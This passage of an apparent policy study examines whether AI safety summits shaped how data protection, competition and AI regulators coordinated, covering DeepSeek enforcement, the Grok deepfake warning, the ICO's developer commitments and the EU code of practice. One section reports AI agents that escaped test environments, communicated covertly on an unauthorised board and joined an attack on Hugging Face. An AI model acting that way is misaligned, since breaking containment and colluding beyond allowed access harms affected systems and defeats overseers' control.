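A shortage of staff is a more plausible explanation for the ANPD than for any other authority considered here. The ANPD started work in 2020 with 36 posts, all filled by people on loan from other public bodies, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It decided cases independently but depended on the president's office for its budget and administration. In 2024 the government allowed it to hire 213 people on temporary contracts, but they were not due to arrive until 2026. By then the ANPD had become a full regulatory agency, gained responsibility for protecting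 children online, and had 200 new specialist posts to fill. With so few people and a major new duty, it could reasonably have put domestic work first.

The ANPD never gave a lack of staff as its reason for missing a summit, and it ran a pilot AI sandbox and held its first international data protection meeting despite being short of staff. A lack of staff may limit how much an authority does abroad without determining which forum it chooses.

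Many governments also lack technical capacity. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The study covers countries, not individual regulators, but it suggests that a new authority or a seat in a forum does not by itself provide the expertise to use it.

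### The US Federal Trade Commission before and after 2025

Changes at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025 provide a test of whether national politics affects participation. Andrew Ferguson became chair after the change of president in January, replacing Lina Khan, who had signed the 2024 joint statement on AI. In February, an executive order brought independent agencies, including the FTC, under closer White House supervision, and in March the president dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners.

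There is no clear sign that this made the FTC easier to include in American delegations, as it should have if independence had been keeping the agency out. The FTC is not on the official lists for Bletchley Park or Seoul, both held under the previous president, and it is unclear whether any of its staff went to Paris or New Delhi with the American delegation. The FTC continued its other international work, including at the Seoul competition forum in 2025 and the G7 privacy roundtable in 2026.

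The change of government therefore seems to have affected what the FTC says about AI more than the forums where it speaks. However, a few appearances are weak evidence, and they cannot show whether the agency would have done more under its previous leadership.

### Which explanations fit the cases

| Case | Reason stated in public | Explanation it supports (inferred) | Explanation it weakens (inferred) |
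|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, 2023 | Subject outside their work (CMA and DRCF only) | Agenda; limits of the law | Staff and money; keeping a distance |
| European Commission | Represents the EU | Hosts invite governments | Keeping a distance |
| CNIL in Paris | Promote AI that respects rights | Agenda; number of places | Keeping a distance |
| PIPC in Paris | Promote data protection internationally | Agenda | Staff and money |
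| CCI in New Delhi | AI needs coordination among regulators | Agenda; number of places | Keeping a distance |
| FTC | None found | Hosts invite governments | National politics |
| Singapore's IMDA | Share testing methods | Hosts invite governments | Keeping a distance |
| Japan's regulators | None found | Hosts invite governments | National politics; staff and money |
| Kenya | National technology strategy | Hosts invite governments | None clearly |
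| Nigeria's authority | None found | Agenda | Staff and money |
| Brazil's ANPD | None found | Hosts invite governments; staff and money | None clearly |

The tendency to invite governments accounts for the widest range of cases, including the Commission's seat, Kenya's envoy and the difference between Japan's ministry and its independent commissions, but almost no one has stated it as a reason. Regulators' own statements give the most support to the agenda as a reason, though these come mostly from two British bodies. A wish to keep a distance has the least support. A shortage of money is a convincing explanation only for small authorities, such as the ANPD in its early years.

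Several explanations are impossible to separate with these cases because the number of places and the agenda changed together. Bletchley Park was small and concentrated on frontier risks, while Paris and New Delhi were large and covered much more. Seoul comes closest to separating the two factors, because its agenda included disinformation and bias but it remained small. No national regulator appears on its official list, which suggests that a broader agenda is not enough without more places or a willing host, but the list was incomplete.

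It is equally hard to tell whether a regulator stays away because of a forum's agenda or because of the limits of its legal mandate, since a regulator calls a subject irrelevant when its statute does not cover it. The best test would be a regulator with legal power over the most advanced models and no role in diplomacy. The EU AI Office has that power, but it is part of the Commission and would probably have a seat at the forums even without it.

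Finally, outsiders cannot tell an authority that would have refused an invitation from one that never received one. The Bletchley Park invitation list would distinguish the two, at least for that summit. When an MP asked for it in November 2023, the minister pointed instead to the published list of organisations that had attended.

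## Enforcement cases and policy records as evidence of coordination

Taking part in a forum matters little unless it changes what a regulator does. Enforcement cases are the best place to look for such a change, because authorities date their orders and often explain them. If a forum had helped authorities coordinate, they might have shared information through it or made similar demands of the same company soon after it met. Policy texts are another place to look, since a promise made at a summit may later appear in a law.

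### DeepSeek, early 2025

In late January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act, asking DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and where it kept the data. The company replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU data protection law. But the website still worked in Italy, and on 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

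Other authorities followed within days. *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study on the website AI-Regulation.com, collects their actions, which differed widely.

| Authority | First step | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 28 January: questions to the company | Order of 30 January, still in force a year later |
| Ireland | 29 January: questions to the company | None published a year later |
| South Korea | Late January: questions to the company | Downloads paused in mid-February; service restored within ten weeks |
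| Lithuania | 11 February: warning to the public | None reported |
| Germany | 14 February: joint investigation by several regional authorities | Notices to Apple and Google in June, which both companies declined to follow |

One reason for the variety is that DeepSeek had no main office in the EU, so under the GDPR each national authority could act alone. A company with such an office usually deals with one lead authority, as many American developers do with Ireland's. DeepSeek did not appoint a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires, until late May.

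The authorities coordinated through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). At its plenary meeting on 11 February, members shared what they were doing about DeepSeek. They agreed to widen the board's existing ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general and to make it "the forum for coordination on DeepSeek" (minutes of the *102nd Plenary meeting*, EDPB, 2025). They also decided to create a quick response team for urgent matters, without limiting any authority's power to act by itself. *AI companies see EU data protection authorities set up AI enforcement* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the wider task force followed Italy's order, so the board organised the response after Italy had acted alone.

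On the same day, five data protection authorities signed their joint declaration in Paris. The French and Irish signatories also had representatives at the board's meeting. The board's decision was the more practical form of cooperation because it assigned a named company to a working group, while the declaration set out general commitments. EU law had created the board years before the first AI summit.

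#### How did South Korea fit in?

South Korea's PIPC is not a member of the board, so it needed another way to share information. It had already written to DeepSeek in late January, before the summit. Its own analysis then found that the app was sending user information to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok (The Korea Times, 2025). The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while fixing the problems, and the company agreed. The apps were removed from local app stores on the evening of Saturday, 15 February (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025).

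The suspension began four days after the PIPC's event with the French authority in Paris. The two authorities could have discussed DeepSeek there, but the PIPC justified its recommendation with its own technical findings, and there is no public evidence that the meeting influenced the outcome.

The evidence of informal contact is better. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said she supported her colleagues' actions in Italy, Belgium, South Korea and elsewhere, and that her office was "in regular communication with our peers" about DeepSeek and other issues. White reported her remarks just before the summit in *Global AI questions swirl ahead of AI Action Summit*. Kind wanted a response across jurisdictions but said her office would first decide which of its own powers suited the case.

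The PIPC also planned to use the Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul that September to develop the cooperation begun over DeepSeek into something more permanent, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended*. The Assembly's interim chair until that meeting, Bulgaria's data protection commissioner, also sat on the EDPB. No joint inquiry into DeepSeek appears to have come out of the Assembly.

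#### Other reasons for the same timing

Consumer organisations filed complaints against DeepSeek in Belgium, Portugal and Spain between 29 January and 3 February. All three belong to an international group, Euroconsumers, so some of the apparent coordination between authorities may have started with the complainants.

The authorities also differed in their legal reasoning. *DeepSeek One Year Later* suggests that some of them confused two situations. In one, a company in Europe sends personal data to China, which triggers the GDPR's rules on international transfers. In the other, a company in China collects the data directly from users in Europe, and it is less clear that those rules apply. With closer coordination, the authorities could have agreed on whether they do before making public statements.

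The study also gives two possible reasons why DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator in South Korea but resisted the one in Italy. The PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, and DeepSeek may have cared more about some markets than others. Its worldwide downloads grew by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model, so it could lose the Italian market and still expand quickly.

### The deepfake warning of February 2026

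The second case began around the turn of the year, when users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities warned against spreading AI-generated images of people without their knowledge or consent. They were especially worried about cyberbullying and other harm to children and other vulnerable groups, according to Agence Europe's *61 European and global data protection authorities warn of danger of upsurge*.

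Several regulators had acted before the joint statement, so it did not prompt their actions. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission followed on 26 January under its law on large online platforms, the UK's ICO on 3 February under data protection law, and the Irish Data Protection Commission on 17 February. The statement could still have helped smaller authorities, which gained a common position they could cite without running their own investigations.

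The British and Irish actions, at least, matched more closely than those in the DeepSeek case. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO is investigating X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs the social network in Europe. The Irish authority is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company over the same kind of images. The two authorities could usefully exchange evidence, but it is not public whether they have.

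The 61 signatures also represent fewer than 61 independent decisions, because the EDPB signed as a body and many of its national members signed separately. The total is still three times that of the declaration on data governance, which had collected 20 signatures in seven months.

The 61 data protection authorities are much more likely to have agreed on the text of the warning in their own forum, the Global Privacy Assembly, than at the New Delhi summit the week before. The Assembly has a working group on enforcement cooperation. Governments and companies could have discussed sexual deepfakes at the summit, but it was due to end only three days before the warning, and agreeing on a text usually takes longer than that.

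### The ICO's commitments from ten developers

The ICO's announcement of 8 October 2026 had a longer and more domestic history. In January 2024 the ICO began consulting on how data protection law applies to generative AI, and it received more than 200 responses. That December, Almond (2024) wrote in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* that the main finding was a serious lack of transparency, especially about training data. The consultation also covered the legal basis for copying data from the web and people's rights over data inside models, which were not the main subjects of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

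In 2025 the ICO chose eleven developers to supervise. Stan lists the ICO's criteria as the risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market, and use of higher-risk training data. Ten companies appear in the announcement because the ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened the formal investigation into Grok.

Ministers also had some influence. In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI (ICO, 2026), but the ICO had already chosen the companies and begun supervising them.

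The ICO expects developers to meet the usual legal duties on training data and to show that their safeguards reduce risk. Some of the resulting changes are modest and affect what companies tell people more than how they train models. Anthropic rewrote a privacy policy to explain why it uses non-customers' data at each stage of building a model. Apple promised to add details about its safety measures and data filters to its documents (Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). The ICO acknowledges that current training methods make compliance technically difficult, and it has raised the problem with the government.

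#### Did other authorities make the same demands?

The ICO and the EDPB have broadly similar expectations, and both face the same problem with especially sensitive data. A developer that copies billions of web pages will almost certainly collect some, but the GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, and none of the exceptions fits the training of large models well.

Jameson explains the EDPB's proposed answer, which draws on a court ruling about search engines. A small amount of sensitive data may fall outside the prohibition if four conditions hold:

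- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
- The developer did not mean to collect the data.
- It was genuinely difficult to know beforehand that the data would be there.
- The developer takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

The authorities are thus working on the same legal questions at the same time, as the first commitment in the 2025 joint declaration would predict. But both inherited almost the same law from when Britain was in the EU, so they would have faced these questions anyway.

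DeepSeek is on the ICO's list. In January 2025 it told the Garante that EU law did not apply to it, but by October 2026 it was making or promising changes for the British authority. The ICO may have benefited from earlier pressure by other authorities, and DeepSeek's experience in South Korea had shown that cooperation could quickly restore access to a market. DeepSeek may also just have grown and had more lawyers. No AI safety forum visibly contributed to either outcome.

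### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that agents had left a test environment and entered other systems.

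The public record does not show which regulator asked questions first in this case. On 8 October, the ICO made public its questions to three developers and AISI. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

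The authorities were asking about similar events under different laws. The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, can examine whether agents put personal data at risk, while the Commission can examine whether the developers met the AI Act's duties on systemic risks. Some lawyers argue, however, that the Act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the ICO might have a firmer legal basis for some of its questions than the EU body created to supervise such models.

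AISI and the EU AI Office both belong to the Network, so they could have shared information through it, and AISI could have passed that information to the ICO. No public source shows that this happened, and the authorities had little need to share information this way at first because the companies had publicly disclosed the incidents. The Network would have been more useful for technical questions, such as whether a developer's test environment had been reasonably secure by the standards of the time.

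The incidents clearly affected political meetings. In September and November, governments issued two appeals on advanced AI, and the first cited systems that had escaped safety tests. In this case, influence seems to have run from the incidents to the forums, while the regulators used powers they already had.

### From the Seoul commitments to the EU code

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, made by sixteen companies at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, are the best candidate for a summit pledge that led directly to law. The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. Fourteen months after the Seoul summit, the European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, whose safety and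 security chapter addresses many of the same topics.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company writes and publishes it | The company writes it, keeps it up to date and gives it to the AI Office |
| Which risks | "Severe" risks, which the company identifies | Must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation |
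| Limits | The company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk | The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Outside testing | Consider it "as appropriate" | Required, with exceptions, for example if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe |
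| Serious incidents | No duty to tell an authority | Report to the AI Office, within two to fifteen days of learning of the company's possible involvement |

The Seoul text and the code share four central ideas: a written framework, thresholds, a promise to stop, and responsibility inside the company for carrying it out. The code adds a regulator that receives the documents, and it sets deadlines for reporting incidents to that regulator. A company has five days to send its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Like the Seoul text, the code largely leaves the most important decision, how much risk is too much, to the companies.

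#### Did the ideas come from Seoul?

The AI Act already contained its basic duties on systemic risks, including the reporting of serious incidents, when the companies made their promises on 21 May 2024. The European Parliament had approved the Act in March, and the member states gave their final approval on the same day as the promises.

The Seoul summit could have influenced the details of the code, because drafting began afterward. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when helping to draw up such a code. The Seoul commitments were the most prominent one available, and the European Commission had taken part in the summit. The two processes also shared experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park and was one of the chairs who drafted the code.

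But the Seoul text and the EU code may both have drawn on the companies' ideas. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI published a similar framework that December. The Seoul text spread an approach that two signatories already used, and some of the same companies then took part in consultations on the EU code. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, sees the combination of a binding law and a voluntary code as a sign that technology companies are becoming joint stewards of EU regulation. The paper warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. If that is correct, companies took their ideas to both the summit and the consultations, and the summit mattered less than the timeline suggests.

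The signatories also differ. Meta made the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, while xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. A company's promise at a summit therefore did not guarantee that it would accept a more detailed version supervised by a regulator. Meta still has to follow the AI Act, so it must show the AI Office by other means that it manages systemic risks.

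The Seoul summit probably had some influence on the code. It gave the drafters a text that sixteen companies had already accepted in public, which made it harder for those companies to argue that thresholds or frameworks were unworkable. A stronger claim would need drafting records that show where particular wording came from. Even then, the influence would have passed through the Commission, so it would provide little evidence about national data protection or competition authorities, which had no seats of their own at the summit.

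### What Digital Policy Alert counted

A few prominent cases may be unusual, so a broad count of policy decisions is a useful check. Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital policy around the world, published a comparison of domestic and international AI governance in November 2026. It covered 1,756 domestic developments, 84 laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions, and nine international frameworks. It found that consumer protection receives more attention in domestic policy than in the international frameworks.

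A "development" is a single step by a public body. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Expanded scope of EDPB task force regarding potential enforcement actions* records the board's decision on DeepSeek and classifies it under data governance. The entry is dated 12 February 2025, but the minutes show that the board decided on 11 February. A one-day error hardly affects a total of 1,756, but it could mislead someone using the entries to work out which authority acted first.

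A count of policy developments measures activity, but comparing the laws and regulations themselves shows what companies have to do. Digital Policy Alert made such a comparison in 2024, sorting the requirements in eleven sets of AI rules by the OECD's AI Principles and by policy area. The rules drew on ten policy areas, and more than half of the requirements concerned regulatory compliance and transparency, or standards for design and testing. Consumer protection, data governance and content moderation appeared less often.

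The 2026 finding on consumer protection fits the attendance records. Authorities that handle consumer complaints have rarely had their own seats at AI safety forums, and negotiators of international frameworks mostly come from foreign and technology ministries. If consumer authorities had taken part, the frameworks might have covered refunds, misleading claims about AI products or contracts that are hard to cancel.

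Another possible and simpler explanation is that international frameworks leave out consumer protection on purpose. Countries can protect shoppers fairly well through their own laws, but no country can deal alone with a model that someone misuses from abroad. If so, the gap is a sensible division of work.

Counts also give very different steps equal weight. Italy's order against DeepSeek and a ministry's call for comments could each count as one development, so a country that announces many small steps looks more active than one that passes a single strict law. Even a close match between domestic laws and the frameworks would not have proved that the frameworks shaped the laws, since the same governments write both.

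### Two political calls in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of the most advanced AI models. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led the initiative. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, but not the US, China, the UK, France, Japan or India. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reported that the number of countries had grown to more than 30 by October.

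The signatories wanted developers to let qualified outside experts assess their models, and wanted a rule requiring developers to test models before release. They asked governments and regional bodies to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members consider a new international body that could set standards, verify that developers follow them, and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

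The call for mandatory testing implies a large role for regulators, because testing can be mandatory only if an authority can order it and punish refusals. In Stanciuc's account, however, the call does not specify any existing kind of authority for the job. The EU AI Office already has some of the necessary powers. A country that separates testing from enforcement, as Britain does, would probably have to combine them or create a new body.

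Komaitis supports mandatory testing but doubts the need for a new global body. He is more worried that governments depend on developers for the evidence they need to regulate them, and he wants to build technical capacity in many places first. His model is the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards and regional ones coordinate addresses. Existing regulators could fit into such a network fairly easily, each handling its own subject. The disadvantage is that the network would be slow to respond to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because someone would still have to decide which regulator acts first.

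The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

French president Emmanuel Macron named three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their systems down, but they did not agree on common limits to risk. The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

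Regulators have a smaller role here than in the September call. Companies sign alongside governments and make voluntary promises, with no authority to check them. Macron described the roughly 50 participants as heads of state and government, heads of AI laboratories, researchers and experts, but did not mention regulators. An independent evaluator could tell the public that a model is dangerous but could not take it off the market.

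Regulators could still use the promises. If a company says publicly that it can shut a system down and later cannot, a consumer authority might treat the statement as misleading. The AI Office could also question a developer whose AI Act documents describe weaker safeguards than it promised in Paris. No regulator had publicly taken either step by early December, less than a month after the signing.

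### What would have happened without the forums?

Measuring the forums' effect requires comparing what regulators did with what they would have done if the forums had never met. Nobody can observe the second, so the closest substitute is a similar case from before the summits, such as the one involving ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, citing problems with training data, transparency and children's access. The EDPB set up its task force in April, more than six months before the Bletchley Park summit. The Garante lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes.

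In the DeepSeek case in 2025, Italy again acted first and the same task force coordinated the work. This suggests that European data protection authorities would have worked together on it without any summits. But these are only two cases, and they are not evidence about the AI Office or authorities outside Europe.

Comparing countries is no easier. Most countries with active data protection authorities sent government representatives to at least one summit, so there are few non-participating countries to compare them with. The authorities that took part were also those already working on AI. The French and South Korean regulators had AI experts and open cases before they organised their event in Paris, so their later activity would probably have been high anyway.

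When a public event prompts both forum activity and enforcement, it can look as though one influenced the other. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, regulators sent questions and leaders issued appeals. Forum activity and enforcement would appear to rise together, even if neither had affected the other.

Influence can also be missing from the records. A regulator might learn informally from a colleague at a summit that a company had given two countries different answers, and then ask the company a better question. Neither regulator would normally publish this. Carly Kind's remark about regular contact with her peers shows that such exchanges happen, but not what anyone learned from them or whether the people involved had met through a summit.

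Internal documents could settle some of these doubts, such as an email in which an authority drops or adds a demand after a call from abroad. Among public records, the EDPB's minutes come closest because they connect a dated discussion with a decision about a named company. But some passages are missing, and the board lists protecting ongoing investigations among its possible reasons for leaving text out.
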